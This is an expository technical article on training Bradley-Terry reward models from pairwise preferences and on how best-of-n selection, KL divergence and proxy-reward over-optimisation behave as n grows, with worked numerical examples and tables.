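# Bradley-Terry reward models and best-of-n sampling: how reward-model accuracy and selection pressure scale together

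## Scoring answers and keeping the best one

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a reward model scores each answer, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. In its classic form, the reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, under the assumption that these choices follow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Because the scores are imperfect estimates of quality, picking the highest one tends to select answers whose quality the reward model has overestimated.

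Selection has something to work with because a language model does not hold one fixed answer to a prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over answers, and every run is a fresh draw from that distribution. One draw may contain a mistake that the next one avoids. The model that supplies the draws, before anyone selects among them, is the base policy. ("Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions; here the action is an answer.)

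### From choices to scores

People who judge answers often find it easier to compare them than to grade them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found that in some domains comparing clips was easier than giving them absolute scores. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, since qualities such as tone and politeness have no single correct form.

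The running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A person asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions change, and the person prefers this answer. The label records only which answer the person preferred, not why or by how much. A reward model has to generalise from thousands of such labels to prompts and answers that nobody has compared.

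A reward model maps a prompt and an answer to one number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by one point should be chosen about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

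### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score the learned reward model gives an answer, and the gold reward is the answer's true quality. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest proxy reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) states the aim as returning an answer with high gold reward, using as few samples as possible, when the proxy reward is the only access to the gold reward.

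The gold reward is hard to measure in practice. In mathematics and programming, researchers can often use correctness. For matters of taste they can ask people, but people disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers carefully, yet the labellers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Human labels are also expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used them as proxies. This method gives a gold reward for any answer at almost no cost. However, the proxies' errors are those of small networks imitating a larger one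 of the same design, and a network imitating people may make different errors.

### Four answers, then a fifth

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a long post, and the base policy produces four candidate summaries. The numbers below are invented, and both columns use a ten-point scale so they are easy to compare.

| Answer | Description | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short, accurate, complete | 8 | 7.1 |
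| B | Longer, accurate, omits one point | 7 | 7.6 |
| C | Vague | 5 | 5.2 |
| D | Misses the main point | 3 | 3.5 |

Best-of-4 returns B, although A is better. The reward model is still decent, since it ranks five of the six pairs of answers correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Selection also helps, because B has a gold reward of 7, while an answer picked at random would average 5.75. A perfect scorer would get 8.

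The pool now has a fifth summary, E, which is very long, fluent and wrong about what happened in the post. Its gold reward is 2, but the reward model has learned to associate length with quality and scores it 9.4. Best-of-5 therefore returns E, the worst answer in the pool, and does worse than a random pick would on average.

This kind of length bias occurs in real reward models, though it is usually milder. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

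The harm an answer like E does depends on how often it comes up and how many answers one draws. If it makes up one draw in a thousand, it appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so it would barely affect measured pairwise accuracy. With the same reward model, a best-of-4 run has a 0.4% chance of including such an answer, while a best-of-1,000 run has a 63% chance of including at least one and will select it unless another answer scores above 9.4.

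### Measuring selection pressure

Selection pressure is how far selection moves the output from what the base policy would have produced. The simplest measure is n. A more general one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a base policy that gives each with probability 0.5. Draw two answers and keep a right one if there is one. The output is now right with probability 0.75 and wrong with probability 0.25. To get the KL divergence, take for each outcome the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up:

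0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when selection leaves the output distribution unchanged. If the base policy is right half the time, a selector that makes the output right every time produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the base policy is right only once in a hundred draws, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, because selection has made a rare answer common. The divergence would be infinite if the new distribution included an answer that the base policy never gives, but this cannot happen with best-of-n because every candidate comes from the base policy.

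KL divergence doesn't measure whether selection made the answers better or worse. A scorer that kept a wrong answer whenever there was one would also produce 0.131 nats.

Gao and colleagues plot their results against KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, they calculate it from n with a formula that gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. They warn against using KL divergence to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning has a far larger KL divergence for a similar change in reward.

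As n grows, the average proxy reward of the selected answer cannot fall, because a larger pool has at least as high a maximum. The gold reward can fall. It may also rise, but more slowly than the proxy, as when the reward model scored answer B at 7.6 and its true quality was 7. In that case selection still improved the answer. Over-optimisation occurs when more selection raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, as happened when answer E was added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats a rise in quality followed by a fall as the characteristic pattern of standard best-of-n. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

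### Where the method came from and who uses it

The pipeline grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and the researchers fitted a neural network's scores to those choices and trained the robots to increase their scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach novel behaviours like the backflip. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language models, with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. They also used best-of-n to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of summary quality. Summaries selected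 by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those selected by the reward models.

The most direct use today is at inference, when a model answers a user. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the computing power of 256 samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic did not offer this in its deployed product at the time. Coding tools have since adopted the method. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small scorer that ships with the company's software for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code over many steps. With eight attempts per task, the top-scoring attempt was correct 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random one. These figures cover only the SWE-bench Verified tasks on which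 some attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other tasks, as *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) explains, no selector can beat chance, so the gain over the full benchmark would be smaller.

The OpenHands scorer, which is not a Bradley-Terry model, learned from signs of success in real projects, such as whether the code survived, and from 24 features of the agent's behaviour. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, cites several studies in which generative reward models, which are language models that write their judgements as text, generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. Selection works the same way with any of these scorers, and errors in their scores cause the same problem.

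Developers also use best-of-n to choose training data. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which developers generate many answers to a prompt, use a model of human preferences to pick the best, and fine-tune the language model on it. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes a multilingual version. Several specialised models answered each prompt, and the answer that Cohere's reward models scored highest went into the training set. In human evaluations, such answers could match or beat the human-written references in many multilingual datasets. *Helios* (2025) describes a similar method for an energy-sector language model, with a reward model trained on pairs, but keeps several top answers per prompt. Other work, reviewed in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026),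 trains a model to imitate the output of best-of-n, so that users get a similar result from a single sample. In all these cases, an overrated answer does lasting damage because the next model learns from it.

Researchers also use best-of-n to test reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven sets of tasks. A model's accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' tastes, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between benchmark and best-of-n results, and 0.09 for two rival benchmarks. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that two scorers with nearly identical results in selection could give very different results in reinforcement learning. *Learning Process Rewards via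 Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests selection with 8 to 128 samples but reports only the average over all sizes, so readers can't tell whether the extra samples helped.

### How large should n be?

Extra samples cost money and take time, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* notes that each one adds less than the one before. Whether they add anything depends on the scorer. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the scorer SWE-RM on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with Nemotron 3 Ultra as the base policy. Going from four attempts to eight raised the share of tasks with at least one success (evidently what their "Best-of-N" row records) from 73.0% to 76.2%. But the success rate of SWE-RM's picks went from 62.2% to 61.6%, and that of random picks from 59.0% to 58.6%. SWE-RM's drop of 0.6 points amounts to three tasks, too few to count as over-optimisation.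 With Qwen 3.6 27B as the base policy, the success rate of its picks rose from 66.2% to 67.6%.

Someone with a reward model usually knows its pairwise accuracy and can choose n freely. At that accuracy, how large should n be, and how much gold reward does the selection gain?

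## How a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

A one-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), which is the 73% from the opening section. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, usually written σ(r_a − r_b). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry later arrived at it independently.

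*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive the formula. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if a beats b at odds of 3 to 1 and b beats c at 2 to 1, then a beats c at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition (ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6), so each competitor needs only one number, and the log-odds of any match are the difference between two of these numbers. A rival model by Thurstone and Mosteller uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function, and the two usually give very similar fits.

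### From players to answers

In sport, each player gets a separate score, estimated from many matches. Public leaderboards for language models work the same way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average.

Answers to prompts are much harder to score, because each answer typically appears in only one comparison. A dataset with 100,000 answers then has 50,000 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each of N answers would take on the order of N log N comparisons, or about a million in this case. Separate scores would also be useless for best-of-n, which has to score new answers.

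Statisticians had the same problem with new sports teams, and in 1973 Springall solved it by computing a team's score from its features. Similarly, a reward model computes an answer's score from the text of the prompt and the answer. It uses the same weights for all prompts and answers, and learns them from all the comparisons in the dataset.

### One training step

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that a person (or another language model) preferred. The reward model is a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. The new layer, called a scalar head, multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results to get one score.

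For each pair, the training program computes the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. Take the two answers about the South African president. Suppose the reward model starts by giving 1.4 to "Jacob Zuma" and 0.4 to the answer with Ramaphosa, which the person preferred. The gap is −1, the predicted probability of the actual choice is 27%, and the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.31. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 on every pair, so 0.693 is the chance level.

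The program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so the strength of the correction is one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice:

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Strength of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
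| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pairs that the reward model ranks against their labels get the largest corrections. This helps when the labels are right. But if a pair is mislabelled and the reward model ranks it correctly with a gap of 3, the correction is 0.95 in the wrong direction, as large as the combined corrections from twenty correctly labelled pairs with the same gap.

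The correction to the scalar head is proportional to the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers, so anything the answers have in common cancels out. A pair of equal length therefore has little effect on how the head scores length, but if the chosen answer is usually longer across the dataset, the head learns to score longer answers higher.

People often disagree about which answer in a pair is better. If three out of four prefer the same answer, the corrections balance when the model predicts a 75% chance that a person will prefer it, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or 1.10 points. The average loss on such pairs can't fall below 0.56, however good the reward model is. The score gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. A spelling mistake that every reader notices can produce a larger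 gap than a factual error that only a third of readers catch.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used a typical recipe in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained each network for one epoch (one pass through the data) in batches of 64 pairs, trying ten learning rates between 0.0000005 and 0.000005. They saved a copy every 20 steps and kept the one with the highest pairwise accuracy on validation data.

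### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 2 from every score for another therefore leaves the loss unchanged. As a result, an answer that scores 3 on a cooking question is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a proof. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but it would affect a rule such as "accept any answer that scores above 2".

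Labels that compare answers to different prompts would fix these offsets. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated labels and found that best-of-500 picked better answers, mainly when two answers to the same prompt would have been similar in quality. Their explanation is that labels on near-equal answers are mostly noise. In one of their worked examples, labellers' accuracy rises from 67.5% to 84.3% when the answers vary about three times as much in quality. But the simulated labels came from a reward model, which can score an answer to any prompt, while people may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

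Even within one prompt, comparisons determine some scores much more precisely than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the conditions for estimating scores in the classical case, where each item has its own score. A chain of comparisons has to link all the items. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, nothing in the data relates the first pair's scores to the second's. Wins also have to run in both directions. An item that wins every comparison has no finite best estimate, because a higher score always fits the data better. One remedy is to penalize large scores.

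Between these extremes, precision depends on the number of comparisons. If two answers are about equally good and people compare them 100 times, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.2 points. With four comparisons, the standard error is one point, which is the gap at which people prefer the better answer 73% of the time. Comparing two answers indirectly, through a third, also helps, but each link adds error. With 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C, the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 0.28.

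A reward model scores every answer with the same weights, so an answer that nobody has compared still gets a score based on similar answers. That score is less reliable when the answer is unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if few training pairs contain summaries like the long, fluent and wrong summary E, its score is an extrapolation, and the training loss would hardly change if that score were several points higher.

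Pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality also provide little information about the size of the gap between their scores. A gap of 5 points predicts a 99.3% win rate and a gap of 7 predicts 99.9%, and it would take thousands of labels to tell these apart. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a Bradley-Terry network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true scores up to a constant. Their error bound grows as win rates approach 0 or 100%, so they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality. Close pairs are best for estimating the size of a gap, but labels on very close pairs are mostly noise.

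### Where the assumptions fail

Sun and colleagues apply the formula to human labels by assuming that every answer has a fixed true value, and that a person comparing two answers adds a personal bias to each value and picks the answer with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, independently for every pair.

A fixed true value means that everyone shares one scale. Suppose instead that 60% of people favour detailed answers by two points and 40% favour short ones by two points. Detailed answers then win 58% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them 0.3 points higher. Nobody in the population holds this mild preference, and best-of-n, which ignores the size of the gap, would give everyone the detailed answer. Some statistical models give each group of raters its own scores, but Fang and colleagues call these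 models notoriously difficult to analyse.

A single scale also can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More generally, 16 answers have 120 pairwise win rates, which the Bradley-Terry model describes with 15 free parameters.

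The assumption that errors are independent matters most for large datasets. Independent errors average out as labels accumulate, but a labeller who likes long answers makes the same mistake on every pair, and more labels from that person only reinforce the reward model's bias toward length. Fang and colleagues add that the usual analysis also assumes pairs are chosen without regard to the items' quality, which developers violate whenever they deliberately pair a good answer with a bad one.

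### Does selection need Bradley-Terry?

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary for choosing answers. Doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that keeps the scores in the same order, doesn't change which answer best-of-n returns. A reward model used for selection therefore only needs to rank answers correctly, not predict how often people will choose one over another.

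An alternative to Bradley-Terry training is ordinary classification. This method splits each pair, labels the chosen answer a win and the rejected one a loss, and trains a classifier to tell wins from losses. An answer's score is the classifier's log-odds of a win, which estimates how likely the answer is to beat an average opponent. The method works with any off-the-shelf classifier.

They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models as base policies and a gold reward model in place of human labellers. Each trained reward model then chose among 500 answers per prompt. Classifiers generally improved the gold reward more, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, since the labellers whom Stiennon and colleagues trained agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time,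 although not every disagreement is an error. The reward models in this experiment were small networks and decision trees that took a fixed numerical summary of each text as input. Developers usually retrain the whole language model instead, which may change how the methods rank.

A reward model that ranked every response correctly would be enough for best-of-n selection, but real reward models get only part of the order right. Best-of-n depends on whether they correctly rank the responses they score highest.

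Regression is another alternative. It needs ratings of individual answers, for instance for correctness, coherence and verbosity, and trains the network to predict them. A weighted sum of the predictions then serves as the score. Ahrabian and colleagues compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset that exists in both formats. They tested 40 language models with up to 10 billion parameters as starting points, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 answer pairs. Regression won by a wide margin in most cases:

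| Starting model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3-small-8k-instruct | 72.4 | 74.1 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the regression models trained for two epochs and the Bradley-Terry models for one. Ratings also carry more information than a choice, and the preference version of the dataset leaves out pairs that the labellers could not tell apart. The researchers write that the gap is much smaller for stronger starting models such as gemma-2-9b-it, but their figures show a gap of almost 16 points for that model. They also mention earlier work in which the two methods performed similarly at around 70 billion parameters.

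Regression still depended on preference pairs in this study, because the researchers used them to choose the attribute weights, which could be negative. This weighting may matter a great deal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, also trained regression models on HelpSteer2, but apparently scored responses by a plain average of the attributes, which counts verbosity as a merit. Their models reached 55.8 with gemma-2b-it and 66.0 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, compared with the 64.6 and 77.6 that Ahrabian and colleagues report.

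Zhang and colleagues use both methods at once. Their network has two heads that share the same internal state. One head learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, the other learns ratings by regression, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. With gemma-2b-it and 40,000 pairs, the Bradley-Terry head scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 for a Bradley-Terry model trained alone. With 400,000 pairs the improvement was smaller, from 68.2 to 72.8. The regression head gained more, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 with Mistral. Their 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.0, about the same as the 88.8 of a 70-billion-parameter regression model trained on the same ratings, but the smaller model also trained on 40,000 extra pairs.

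They also tested best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers per prompt. When training started from gemma-2b-it and the test prompts resembled the training data, the gold reward of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's picks fell as n grew, while the gold reward of the two-headed model's picks kept rising. The ratings may help because a Bradley-Terry label doesn't record why an answer won. Even if long answers tend to win, a model trained on separate ratings for correctness and verbosity can still distinguish the two.

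### Data, size and starting point

More and better pairs can make up for a smaller network. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. People verified part of the data, and language models curated the rest following human guidance. The reward models trained on this data have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks.

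Scores on RewardBench 2, where a random pick would score 25%, give a rough idea of how much the data contributed. Malik and colleagues report 84.1 for the new Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B and 73.1 for an earlier Skywork model also built on a Llama 3.1 8B network. The starting network matters too, since the new Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size, scored 78.4.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry models to see which choices matter. Larger networks did better. Of two public collections of pairs, the one from Skywork helped with safety and staying on topic, and the one from the Tulu project helped with factual accuracy. Training on both gave a higher average than training on either alone, for every starting model. In mathematics the starting model mattered most. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, beat Llama-based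 reward models ten times their size.

Developers have usually trained reward models for only one epoch because they feared the network would memorise the preference pairs. But eight of the 18 best models in this study were trained for two. This is evidence that a second epoch can be harmless or useful, though it doesn't establish that two are better than one.

Ahrabian and colleagues found that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. They also built reward models from successive training stages of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model scored 72.9 when built from the raw model and 84.2 when built from the version the Tulu project had fine-tuned on example answers. The score fell to 81.6 after preference training and then to 80.2 after reinforcement learning. These figures come from regression training, so they may not carry over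 exactly to Bradley-Terry.

In *WorldPM* (2025), the benefit of more data and larger networks depended on the task. The networks had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums. They got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and network size increased. On questions with a definite answer, only the larger networks improved. On subjective preferences, there was no trend. One plausible reason is that the Bradley-Terry model assumes everyone ranks answers on the same scale, and more labels can't produce a single correct ranking where people want different things.

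### Pairs that come from best-of-n pools

Developers often use best-of-n to make the training pairs as well. They draw N answers from the base policy, have a judge pick the best one, and pair it with either a random other answer or the worst one. Here N is the number of answers drawn to make a training pair, while n is still the number drawn when the finished reward model is used for selection. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* derives the scores a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs if the judge never errs.

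The cleanest case pairs the best of N with a separate random draw from the base policy. With unlimited data, the learned score of an answer is

ln(probability of being the best of N / probability under the base policy) + a constant for the prompt

Let F be the share of the base policy's answers that an answer equals or beats. If no single answer is very probable, the formula simplifies to (N − 1) × ln F plus a constant. If the rejected answer is the worst of a separate pool, the formula becomes (N − 1) × ln(F / (1 − F)). In both cases the scores put all answers in the right order, but they depend only on an answer's rank among the base policy's answers. An answer at the 99th percentile gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the median.

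The formulas also determine how far apart the scores lie. Relative to the median answer, they give:

| Rank of the answer in the base policy | Random rejected, N = 4 | Random rejected, N = 16 | Worst rejected, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −4.8 | −24.1 | −6.6 |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 99th percentile | 2.0 | 10.2 | 13.8 |

When the rejected answer is chosen at random from a pool of four, the scores of bad answers are far apart and those of good answers are close together. The 90th and 99th percentiles differ by less than 0.3 points, so a small scoring error can reverse their order. This affects best-of-n with a large n, which chooses among these top answers. Pairing the best answer with the worst widens the gap to about 7 points.

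In practice both answers come from the same pool, so the chosen answer is always better than the rejected one. A flexible enough network can then keep lowering the loss by widening every gap between chosen and rejected scores, and no finite set of scores is optimal. If the scores have an upper limit, they approach those of the case without a shared pool as N grows.

A larger pool widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, which helps a reward model rank answers correctly from few labels. But it also concentrates the comparisons on fewer answers. If the rejected answer is picked at random, nearly every pair includes one of the few best answers. If it is the worst in the pool, nearly every pair compares one of the very best answers with one of the very worst. Mediocre answers are then rarely compared with each other, so their relative scores are poorly estimated. *Reward Learning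 from Best-of-N Preference Data* therefore recommends large pools when labels are scarce and small pools when they are plentiful.

Experiments on synthetic data support this. With 8,192 or more training pairs, pools of two answers matched or beat larger pools, and with 131,072 pairs their pairwise accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of pools of eight. On real prompts, large pools helped when there were few pairs and did no harm when there were many. Training on 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs from pools of two, but required twice as many generated answers.

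The recommendation for scarce labels depends on how much human effort each label takes. Finding the best of 16 answers by knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons over four rounds. The paper states that a tournament among N answers takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. If people judge two answers at a time, the 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 require 30,720 judgements, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs from pools of two. Large pools save human effort only if people can pick the best of many answers at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

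A better base policy doesn't always produce better training pairs. The gap between two answers grows with the share of the base policy's answers that fall between them. On a safety dataset, where the task is to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring answers to the pools raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding high-scoring answers also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, because the pools then contained fewer of the plausible mistakes the reward model had to learn to reject.

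## What best-of-n does as n grows

Once the reward model is trained, its scores are fixed. The n draws are independent and best-of-n depends only on the order of their scores, so basic probability theory can describe what it returns, whether or not the scores track true quality.

### How selection reweights answers

Give every possible answer a quantile u, the share of the base policy's answers that score lower. If no two answers share a score, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by that amount:

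| Quantile of the answer | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.5 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 | almost 0 |
| 99th percentile | 3.9 | 13.8 | 0.04 |
| 99.9th percentile | 4.0 | 15.8 | 368 |

With n = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile of reward-model score becomes about 14 times as likely as under the base policy. With n = 1,000, it becomes less likely than under the base policy, because a pool that large almost always contains an answer with a higher score. Best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely, so an answer that the base policy gives once in a million draws can make up at most 0.1% of the output of best-of-1,000, however high its score.

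A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs that each contain the best of n answers and a separate, randomly drawn answer learns the logarithm of this multiplier as its score.

For prompts with only a few possible answers, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. It is the chance that all n draws score at or below that answer, minus the chance that all n score strictly below it. If a base policy gives a poor answer with probability 0.3, a middling one with 0.6 and a good one with 0.1, best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19. The middling answer becomes more likely because it often beats a poor one. With n = 10, its probability drops to 0.35 and that of the good answer rises to 0.65.

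### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base policy. It equals the average quantile of the selected answer, and integrating u × n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1 gives n/(n + 1). The same result follows from symmetry. If n + 1 answers are drawn and one is set aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

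For the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the multiplier and average it over the selected answers:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Win rate on the score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |
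| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why the result is close to ln n. Best-of-n roughly picks from the top 1/n of the base policy's answers, and a rule that always did so would have a divergence of ln n. For large n, the answer best-of-n selects falls outside the top 1/n more than a third of the time, which makes its divergence one nat smaller.

Selection pressure grows only logarithmically with n, so best-of-n can apply only a modest amount with a practical number of answers. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same level.

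Both formulas assume that no single answer is likely enough to appear twice in the pool. Many papers have used the KL formula without this condition, but Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper bound. For example, suppose the base policy returns heads or tails with equal probability, and heads scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that always returns heads, whose KL divergence from the base policy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. The win rate approaches 75% rather than 100%, because the base policy also returns heads half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

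The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in ten million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.002 nats. Page-long summaries easily meet this condition. One-word answers to prompts like "What is the capital of France?" do not, and for such prompts the formula was already loose at around n = 20 in experiments with the language model Gemma.

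When a few high-scoring answers are rare, the true divergence rises in steps as n grows. In one constructed case, the three best answers had probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The divergence levelled off between steps and rose again at around 1,000 and 100,000 draws, when the next answer was likely to be drawn. The researchers offer a better estimate that uses ε, the probability the base policy gives to the returned answer. Its simplest version is ln((1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε), which correctly levels off near ln(1/ε). Plots that use the old formula are conservative, because best-of-n reached the same reward with no more divergence than the plots show.

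### How fast the top score rises

Win rate and KL divergence depend only on ranks, but how much the top score rises also depends on the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose the scores of the base policy's answers follow a normal distribution. The best of n draws should lie near the level that one answer in n exceeds. The upper tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), where z counts standard deviations above the mean. Setting this equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). The approximation runs high at practical sizes. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses a corrected version, which subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) and comes out slightly low:

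| n | √(2 ln n) | With the correction | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.37 | 2.51 |
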